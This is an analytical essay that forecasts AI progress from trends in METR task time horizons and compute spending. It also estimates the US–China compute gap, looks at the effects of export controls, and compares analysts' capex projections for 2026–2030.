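Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and horizons double every four months while compute grows fourfold a year. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If compute grows only twofold a year, its exponential growth rate is half as high, so each doubling of the horizon takes eight months and the wait is 27 months. If spending stays flat and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the wait is 56 months.

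The table adds a case in which compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold after one year. The row for 80 percent success assumes that the 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long as the 50 percent horizon.

| Milestone | Compute grows 4× a year | 2× from the start | 2× after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 15 months |
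| Working month at 80 percent success | 21.5 months | 43 months | 31 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

Whitfill and colleagues found longer delays when they assumed diminishing returns, with the delay for week-long tasks growing from two years to seven.

### Faster horizons without faster compute growth

The seven-month doubling trend has not lasted. After METR enlarged its set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

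Whitfill and colleagues forecast month-long tasks in 2029 on the old trend, which implies week-long tasks in about 2028, or about 2030 with the slowdown. Astra appeared in September 2026, before either date. This contradicts their observation that horizons grow at a steady rate, from which they derived a constant γ. It doesn't refute the idea that slower compute growth would slow progress, since compute growth has not slowed yet.

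The equations can still be right if research compute also began growing faster. Shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four raises its exponential growth rate 1.75-fold, so for the equations to hold, the exponential growth rate of research compute must have risen by the same factor. If research compute used to grow three- to fourfold a year, it would now have to grow 7- to 11-fold a year.

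According to Epoch AI, media reports put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers. About 70 percent went to research and development, compared with roughly half in 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.4-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so its research and development compute grew only about 3.2-fold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* quotes Epoch AI figures that put the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year since 2020.

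*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Labs had used little compute for it, so they could expand it many times over without increasing their total compute. The post estimates that two years of this growth made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, or about two years ahead of it. It predicted that the seven-month doubling time would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, so growth shows no sign of slowing to that pace yet.

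Extra research labor cannot easily explain why horizons began growing faster in 2024. If compute grew fourfold a year and the appendix's estimates are right, research labor would have had to grow about 19-fold a year to speed up horizon growth this much, while OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold. AI tools may supply some of that extra labor now, but they were much weaker in 2024.

The speed-up at Anthropic came later, and METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. METR measured it against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already growing quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though METR was not confident about this.

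If the whole frontier had sped up by a factor of 1.9, METR's central estimate, a four-month doubling time would have dropped to about two months. The reported 3.6 months implies a much smaller speedup, although that figure may average over several years. The two figures also cover different models, because METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased ones. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal ones are added. A single jump would fit Whitfill and colleagues' model more easily than a permanently faster trend would.

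### Limits of the measurements

Part of the faster trend could come from how METR measures it. METR (2026) reported in its January update that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times the central estimate. If task length doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by about five months, which is small compared with the delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast.

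By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. The new measurements added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

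Labs can apply reinforcement learning most easily to work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. If the faster trend comes mainly from reinforcement learning, horizons on other work may be growing more slowly. Naam makes a similar argument using internal data from OpenAI and Google.

A shorter horizon in real work would also lengthen the delay from a compute slowdown. If the real horizon is 30 times shorter than the measured one, a model needs about five more doublings to reach any milestone. Those doublings take 20 months at a four-month pace and 40 months if compute growth halves.

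### How much of the progress comes from compute

Published estimates of compute's share of effective compute growth are close to one another. Whitfill and colleagues used their value of γ to infer that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a seven-month doubling time, that implies training compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. Each share below is the logarithm of compute growth divided by the logarithm of effective compute growth.

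| Estimate | Compute | Algorithms | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.9× a year | 3.5× a year | 52% |
| Crox, from Epoch AI's data | 3.6× | 3.0× | 54% |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75× | 3× | 55% |

Despite this agreement, compute's share is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, which would put compute's share between 27 and 67 percent.

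Spending accounts for only part of compute's contribution. Heffernan quotes Epoch AI's finding that, since 2018, the number of chips in a training cluster has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and their combined growth is 2.55-fold, almost the same as the 2.5-fold investment growth that Genewein and colleagues use. By their figures, growth in spending directly contributes 38 percent of the growth in effective compute.

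These shares don't count the compute used to develop better algorithms. If Whitfill and colleagues' main model is right, experiments produce all algorithmic progress, so compute is ultimately responsible for all of the horizon's growth. In the version that includes human researchers, compute growing fourfold a year accounts for about 86 percent of that growth, and growth in staff accounts for the rest. So if compute stopped growing, progress could slow by about half or stop altogether. There is no past data to show which would happen, because compute has never stopped growing.

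### OpenAI's plans to 2030

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast also depends on a spending plan that OpenAI has changed several times. In September, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. Later that year, OpenAI spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026, it told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, according to National Technology's *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*.

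In July, Hess (2026) reported that the target had risen from $600 billion to $750 billion, in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan later found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation from the same month. The same projections have revenue growing tenfold, according to Shilov (2026) in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027 alone, to $105 billion.

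To show what the larger plan buys, a simple calculation assumes that each total covers 2026 to 2030, OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, and spending then grows at a constant rate while chips improve 1.4-fold a year. The last column repeats the worked example of going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month.

| Compute spending, 2026 to 2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time to month-long tasks |
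|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× | 2.0× | 26.5 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | 2.2× | 23.8 months |
| $856 billion | 1.64× | 2.3× | 22.5 months |

Adding $256 billion to the plan brings the milestone forward by only four months. Even under the largest plan, compute growth slows sharply, to 2.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. Most of the extra money might also go to serving customers. If the research share of OpenAI's compute fell from a half to a third by 2030, research compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year, and the wait would lengthen again to about 25.6 months.

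OpenAI has not yet signed contracts for all of the $856 billion plan. According to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion by 2030 if every project ran on schedule. That is about 72 percent of the plan. The largest agreements are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically last five to eight years. Yearly costs under the contracts peak at $184 billion in 2031. The constant-growth path to $856 billion reaches $366 billion in 2030, so OpenAI would need to sign many more contracts to follow it.

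### Month-long tasks from today's starting point

The forecast changes a great deal if it starts from Astra's horizon of about a working week in September 2026, because reaching a working month then takes only two more doublings. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and assumes that fourfold compute growth produced each doubling time. The seven-month column assumes that the gains from reinforcement learning run out immediately.

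| Yearly growth in research compute | Starting from a 3.6-month doubling | Starting from a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2× | November 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 1.4× (flat spending) | Spring 2029 | August 2031 |

Every date is earlier than the original forecast of 2033, because the faster progress since 2024 outweighs the delay even with flat spending and the slower trend. The dates apply only to well-specified tasks of the kind METR can score automatically, and the newest dates depend on a time horizon that METR has only just begun to measure.

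Research compute growing only twofold a year would still delay longer tasks. A task that takes a working year is 5.6 doublings longer than one that takes a working week. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, with task length doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about May 2028. If compute grew twofold a year, AI would reach them in early 2030. These dates are based on the assumption that experiments alone drive progress. That could stop being true before a slowdown had its full effect, because AI systems that can do months of research on their own could also speed up the search for better algorithms.

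## American and Chinese compute spending in forecasts of who leads

A slowdown in compute growth would also change the forecast gap between the United States and China. To estimate which country will lead in AI, forecasters compare how much compute each has and convert the difference into how many months one country's models trail the other's.

### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

In early 2025 the United States hosted 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had recorded, and China hosted 15 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025). American compute was therefore five times China's. If American compute has grown by a constant factor each year, the United States had China's present amount some time ago, and that time is the lead:

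- lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If growth is 3.4-fold a year (Dean's rate for the leading lab), a fivefold advantage equals a lead of 1.3 years. At 1.7-fold a year, the lead is 3.0 years, because the leader needed longer to build that advantage.

| Compute ratio | Growth 3.4× a year | 2.5× | 1.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 7 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
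| 10 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |

The formula does not give the date when China would catch up. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the fivefold gap never closes. If Chinese compute grew 3.4-fold a year and American compute 2.5-fold, it would close in ln(5) / ln(3.4 / 2.5), or about 5.2 years.

The calculation also leaves out algorithms. If Chinese labs can use each new method as soon as American labs do, the lead should be calculated from the growth of effective compute. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 3.4 × 3, or about 10-fold, a year, and the lead from a fivefold compute gap shrinks to eight months. If Chinese methods also needed twice as much compute for the same result, the lead would be about a year.

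### China in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

Dean estimates that at the end of 2024 China's four largest technology companies owned 9 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese developers used 14 percent. The difference comes from chips in other countries, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, which he thinks Chinese companies rented or smuggled. He expects the share used by Chinese developers to fall only to about 13 percent by the end of 2027.

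The larger change in his forecast is that China merges its AI work into one national effort and devotes 90 percent of its compute to developing AGI. The Chinese project then has 12 percent of the world's compute, compared with 20 percent for the leading American lab. At growth of 3.4-fold a year, the American lab's 1.7-fold advantage amounts to a lead of five months. If four Chinese companies split the 12 percent equally, the lead over each would be about 19 months. The merger therefore narrows the gap more than growth in Chinese spending does. In 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still buying chips and training models separately.

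Dean also assumes that the United States enforces its export controls poorly and that Chinese chips stay about three years behind Nvidia's. If better enforcement cut the Chinese project's share from 12 percent to 6 percent, the American lead would grow from five months to a year. A lead of a few months also matters much more once AI speeds up research. At ten times the normal pace, which *AI 2027* reaches in the second quarter of 2027, a five-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress.

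Aschenbrenner worried more about electricity, since he thought China could build a 100 GW cluster more easily than the United States. But Chinese AI chips deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much compute per watt as imported ones, according to Goldman Sachs estimates in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. By those estimates, China would need 330 to 1,000 GW of its own chips to match 100 GW of American ones.

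China has so far built data centers faster than it can supply them with chips. The same report cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that China has completed over 24 GW of data centers of all kinds and has about 20 GW more under construction or planned. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 GW by the end of 2026. Goldman found that customers were filling the new Chinese data centers more slowly than expected, partly because Chinese and imported chips were scarce. Aschenbrenner's worry would become more serious if Chinese chips caught up while American permitting and turbine deliveries remained slow.

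### How much Chinese companies spend

SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $35 billion on capex in 2024 and over $50 billion in 2025, and will spend about $100 billion in 2026. The five American companies that Wachter and Wachter studied spent or plan to spend about 6.5 to 7.6 times as much in each of those years. Chinese spending has grown almost as fast as American spending.

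The estimate for 2026 depends heavily on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that ByteDance planned to spend $23 billion the following year, about half of it on AI processors. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering up to about three times the December figure. ByteDance earned roughly $50 billion in profit in 2025, so it could pay for much of this itself, and it has since arranged a $29.6 billion loan.

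The companies' 2025 spending comes from Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figures for Alibaba and Tencent in the table below are based on their third-quarter reports, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*, and the table assumes that rate for the whole year. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in nine months, 179 percent more than a year earlier, according to 李 (2026), *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. The table assumes it will spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

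| Company | Capex in 2025 | Capex in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $25 billion | $29 to $70 billion |
| Alibaba | $19 billion | $30 billion |
| Tencent | $12 billion | $37 billion |
| Total | $56 billion | $96 to $137 billion |

The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend 7.6 times as much as the three Chinese companies at the low end of the range for Chinese spending, and 5.3 times as much at the high end. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, uncertainty about ByteDance's budget alone shifts the forecast American lead by almost five months.

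These totals leave out Huawei, the state-owned telecom companies, local governments' computing centers and startups. Ekonomim's *TikTok'un sahibi ByteDance'tan Çin'de dev yatırım*, a Turkish news report, describes a data center of about 1 GW that DeepSeek is developing in Inner Mongolia. Spending by the Chinese state is especially hard to estimate because it passes through many companies and agencies. If the omitted spending raised SemiAnalysis' figure from $100 billion to $150 billion, the American advantage would fall to about fivefold.

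Capex also misses compute that companies rent. ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud потребуется в 10 раз больше вычислительных мощностей* reports that Alibaba gets much of its new capacity through operating expenses. Tencent's figures, in contrast, overstate its current compute. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's payments were abnormally high in the second and third quarters because it paid in advance under long-term contracts. Some of that money will buy compute only in later years.

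### What a dollar buys in each country

Goldman estimates that Chinese chips cost two to four times as much as imported ones for the same compute, and that they will make up more than half of AI chip shipments in China in 2026. If half of China's chip budget goes to domestic chips at three times the cost, the budget buys two-thirds as much compute as it would if spent entirely on imports. A sevenfold gap in spending then becomes roughly a tenfold gap in compute. If China could buy only domestic chips, the gap would be 21-fold.

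The Ekonomim report puts the up-front cost of a 1 GW AI data center in China at 160 billion yuan ($24 billion), well below Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a typical American one. But if the Chinese site uses domestic chips that do a fifth as much computation per watt as the American site's chips, its compute costs roughly three times as much per unit.

The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?* notes that Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 only in specific cases, and that Nvidia has since made two newer generations of chips. Most experts regard Alibaba's M890 chip, released in May 2026, as a substitute for the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. This delay of about two years is somewhat shorter than Dean assumed.

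China could make up part of the difference by producing more chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) a year. Each of Huawei's 910C chips contains two dies, so twenty million dies would make ten million chips. According to Goldman's report, Huawei's servers produce a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, so those ten million chips would match the output of 1.7 to 3.3 million H800s. By comparison, buyers worldwide added about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025.

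Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and American rules restrict exports of that memory to China. Since SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei plans to use, memory is more likely than die supply to limit production. Higher memory prices also raise costs for all server buyers. They contributed to ByteDance's budget increase in May, and Alibaba's cost of deploying a new server doubled in a year. If server prices double, a company that doubles its budget buys the same number of servers, although each may be faster.

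Cheap electricity offsets part of China's disadvantage. Inner Mongolia has low-cost renewable power and a cold climate that reduces cooling costs. If power costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour there and 8 cents in the United States, an American chip that draws 1 kW uses about $700 of electricity a year. Chinese chips doing the same work would draw 3.3 to 10 kW and use $1,200 to $3,500. Cheap electricity makes these less efficient chips affordable to run, but they still cost more to run than Nvidia's.

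### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have avoided some of these costs by renting American chips in other countries. The US government has moved to stop this. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is less than 1 percent of the first Colossus cluster. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

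The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad come under the rule if the data center later rents them to Chinese companies.

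By Dean's figures, losing all foreign compute would cut China's share of the world's total from 14 percent to 9 percent. That would lengthen the American lead by four months if compute grows 3.4-fold a year, and by six months if it grows 2.5-fold. The real effect will probably be smaller, since some companies will get licenses and others will find ways around the rule.

Tencent's managers said the chip limits would lengthen the training of its next model, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. They did not expect cloud revenue to suffer, because the services behind it can run on Chinese chips. The limits thus seem to slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

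### The predicted lag and the measured lag

A fivefold compute gap, with compute growing 3.4-fold a year, implies that Chinese models trail American ones by 16 months. The measured gaps are much shorter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute puts the leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on its cybersecurity tasks. If task length doubles every four months, a lead of four to seven months means American models can complete tasks about 2 to 3.4 times as long as Chinese models can.

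Shared methods could explain most of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that five times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon 2.1 times as long, which is slightly more than one doubling, or four months of progress at the recent pace and seven at the older one. A fivefold compute gap between labs that use the same methods would produce almost exactly the lag that researchers have measured. But the ratio compares national totals, while the lag depends on the best lab in each country. Chinese labs could learn American methods from published research, steal them, as Aschenbrenner feared, or discover them independently.

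Chinese labs may also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. This costs much less than discovering how to reach the same ability, but the stronger model must be available first. The lag would then depend on how quickly American labs release models, and additional Chinese spending would not shorten it much. If American labs kept their best models private and the Chinese lag grew, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Comparisons of public models also understate the American lead when American labs keep their best models private.

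Efficiency can account for some of the gap too. Scarce chips give Chinese labs a strong reason to economize, and DeepSeek's R1 was an early success. If the real compute gap is closer to tenfold, Chinese labs would need to be twice as efficient to perform as if it were fivefold. But they publish many of their methods, which American labs can also use, so any such advantage should not last long.

Benchmarks may make Chinese models look better than they are, because labs can train for public tests. The Institute's own tasks should be harder to prepare for, and the lag on them is at least as long. But Epoch AI's figure covers open models from any country and the Institute's covers Chinese models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the benchmarks overstate Chinese models' abilities.

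Total compute is also a poor predictor of the best model a country can train. A frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed compute, a sixth of what China had if its share was 15 percent. A Chinese national project could probably have matched the largest American runs, though no single Chinese company could have done so easily. The compute gap has a much more direct effect on how widely a country can use its models. With five times as much compute, American companies can run five times as many copies of an equally demanding model, whether to serve customers or to do research. A forecast based only on the lag between the two countries' best models would miss this advantage.

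### A spending slump in either country

The formula for the lead assumes steady growth, so it can mislead when spending changes suddenly. Suppose that both countries' purchases of compute have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and that the United States has seven times as much compute as China. The lead, meaning the time since the United States had as much compute as China has now, is then 2.1 years. The table shows the effect of flat spending on the lead if chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year and none wear out.

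| Spending from now on | Compute ratio after 3 years | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep growing | 7 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Flat in the United States only | 2.1 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Flat in China only | 23 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Flat in both | 7 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |

An American slump leaves the lead unchanged for two years, because China is still catching up to the amounts of compute that the United States had before the slump. The lead then shrinks quickly, and China overtakes the United States after about 4.4 years. A forecaster who applied the formula one year into the slump, using the new American growth rate of 1.8-fold, would calculate that the lead had grown to 2.7 years.

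But China is unlikely to keep growing at that rate for four years. Tencent expects its capex to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent in 2028 (文, 2026, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*). If spending flattened in both countries at about the same time, the American lead would grow by about five months a year even though the compute ratio stayed the same.

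Alibaba may also spend less than planned. In September 2026 it set a target of more than 20 GW of data center capacity by 2032. HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026) reports that an Alibaba Cloud executive repeated the target on November 17 and said AI capex over the next five years would far exceed 380 billion yuan. Two days later, chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba might lower its capacity target and capex.

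凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) links the change to the new American rule rather than to weak demand. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services had just risen 53 percent in a year, and Wu expected compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028. But Alibaba also had a financial reason to slow down, because its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan.

Even the original target implied slower growth than American labs have had. SemiAnalysis puts Alibaba's capacity in China at about 3.9 GW at the end of 2026, and reaching 20 GW six years later would take growth of 1.3-fold a year. Alibaba has 28 percent of the data center capacity of China's five largest technology companies. If it cut its target to 12 GW and the other four grew at the original pace, the five companies' combined capacity in 2032 would be about 11 percent lower, which would add two or three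 months to the American lead. A cut by one company would therefore have little effect, but a rule forcing every Chinese company to cut by 40 percent would add about seven months if compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Supporters and critics of export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its rule on remote access keeps companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The aim, according to BIS (2026), is to prevent the exploitation of sensitive technologies in ways that threaten national security. Supporters of the controls also argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that a longer lead leaves more time to make powerful AI safe. A control that halves Chinese compute adds more months to the lead when spending slows. It adds seven months if compute grows 3.4-fold a year, nine months at 2.5-fold and 16 months at 1.7-fold.

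Supporters of the rule can also cite Tencent, which expects a longer wait for its next model, and Alibaba, which says the rule will affect its products and services next year. Another argument for the rule is that, while demand for chips exceeds supply, a chip sold to a Chinese buyer is one that an American lab cannot have. An American slump would remove that argument, because Nvidia would have unsold chips. Nvidia would then press harder for permission to sell them to China, just as the compute ratio had begun to fall.

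Critics argue that if Chinese labs' models are only four to seven months behind despite years of controls, the controls seem to have achieved little. Supporters can reply that the lag might have been shorter without them. There is also evidence of leaks. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips were recently found in a data center that China Telecom used, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

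A more serious objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Tencent expects the latest limits to speed up the move to domestic chips. 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba will rely mainly on its chip unit, T-Head, for new AI compute after 2027 and invest heavily to expand its production. In Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu says that domestic computing power is developing faster than Alibaba expected, though he has an interest in saying so because Alibaba sells those chips. Fong writes in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that in-house chips are not a complete solution, because Chinese companies still face difficult problems in manufacturing, packaging and software.

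Suppose export controls halve Chinese compute at once but, by spurring China's chip industry, make it grow faster afterward than it otherwise would have. If the extra growth is 10 percent a year, China needs ln(2) / ln(1.1), or about seven years, to make up the loss. If it is 25 percent, China needs about three years. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should therefore find controls more attractive than someone who expects it in the late 2030s. A spending slump that delayed such AI would strengthen the case against controls, because China would have more time to recover.

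The controls may also change before either argument can be tested. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies could cite this history to challenge the rule, and the government is split over it. Forecasts of China's compute through 2030 therefore need to account for decisions by American courts and officials as well as Chinese budgets.

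## The spending outlook at the end of 2026 and what it implies

The American companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta account for most of the world's spending on AI infrastructure. Together they spent $202 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 108 percent more than a year earlier, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies that ANI (2026) summarized. Most analysts expect spending to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly, and some expect it to level off or fall in 2028.

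### Spending in 2025 and 2026

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $211 billion (twelve months) | −$42.4 billion (twelve months) | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135 to $145 billion |

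Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. Meta (2026) reports it for the quarter and Amazon (2026) for the twelve months to September. Alphabet's results come from Gerut's (2026) *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and Microsoft's from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

The four plans add up to between $720 and $740 billion. Amazon's plan is 1.7 times the $128 billion it spent in 2025, though it includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's spending has grown faster. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and expected to spend $91 to $93 billion in 2025 (Reuters, 2025, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*). Its 2026 plan is almost four times the 2024 figure.

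The plans imply very different fourth quarters. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet must spend $63 to $73 billion to meet its plan. That is 23 to 42 percent more than in the third quarter. Amazon spent $211 billion over the past four quarters, and its spending in each was on average $24 billion higher than a year earlier. If its $220 billion plan counts spending the same way, it leaves room for a fourth quarter only about $9 billion above that of 2025, so Amazon will either slow its spending growth sharply or exceed the plan.

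Chip purchases can also grow much faster than total capex. Microsoft's capex rose 30 percent in a year, but the share going to short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from half to about three-quarters, according to 凤凰网's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Its spending on those assets therefore rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of the increase paid for more expensive memory and storage rather than more compute, according to 第一财经's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). This shift cannot continue for long, because spending the whole budget on short-lived assets would increase purchases of them by only a third.

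### The paths on offer

Analysts' forecasts cover different groups of companies and different kinds of spending.

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus cited by Jefferies | All capex of the four companies | | $1.04 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs | Capex of the hyperscalers | | $1.2 trillion | |
| UBS | AI capex of all companies | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion in 2028 |
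| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | | $1.4 trillion | Little or no growth by early 2028 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | | Falls about 10% in 2028 |
| Consensus cited by Apollo | Capex of the hyperscalers | About $1 trillion | | About $2 trillion by 2030 |

"Consensus" here means the typical forecast among analysts who follow the companies. Asianet Newsable reports UBS's figures, and 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* reports those of Goldman, JPMorgan and Capital Economics. The investment firm Apollo gives the longest projection, in *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, and expects growth to slow sharply in 2027.

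The two consensus figures are based on different definitions. Apollo's starts from about $1 trillion for 2026, while the four companies plan about $730 billion, so Apollo must include more companies or more kinds of spending. Comparing Apollo's 2026 figure with Jefferies' 2027 figure would make it look as if spending were about to stop growing, but comparing the four companies' 2026 plans with Jefferies' figure gives growth of 42 percent.

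UBS and JPMorgan both project $1.4 trillion for 2027 but differ on how much growth that represents. UBS's total is 40 percent above its 2026 estimate, while JPMorgan calls its total almost a doubling. UBS attributes about 80 percent of its total, or about $1.1 trillion, to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. That is close to the consensus for the first four alone.

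Others expect the plateau to begin sooner. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites a projection that the four companies and Oracle will spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow 12 percent in 2028. None of these forecasts is close to Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for 2030, which is four times Apollo's consensus.

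### What the paths buy

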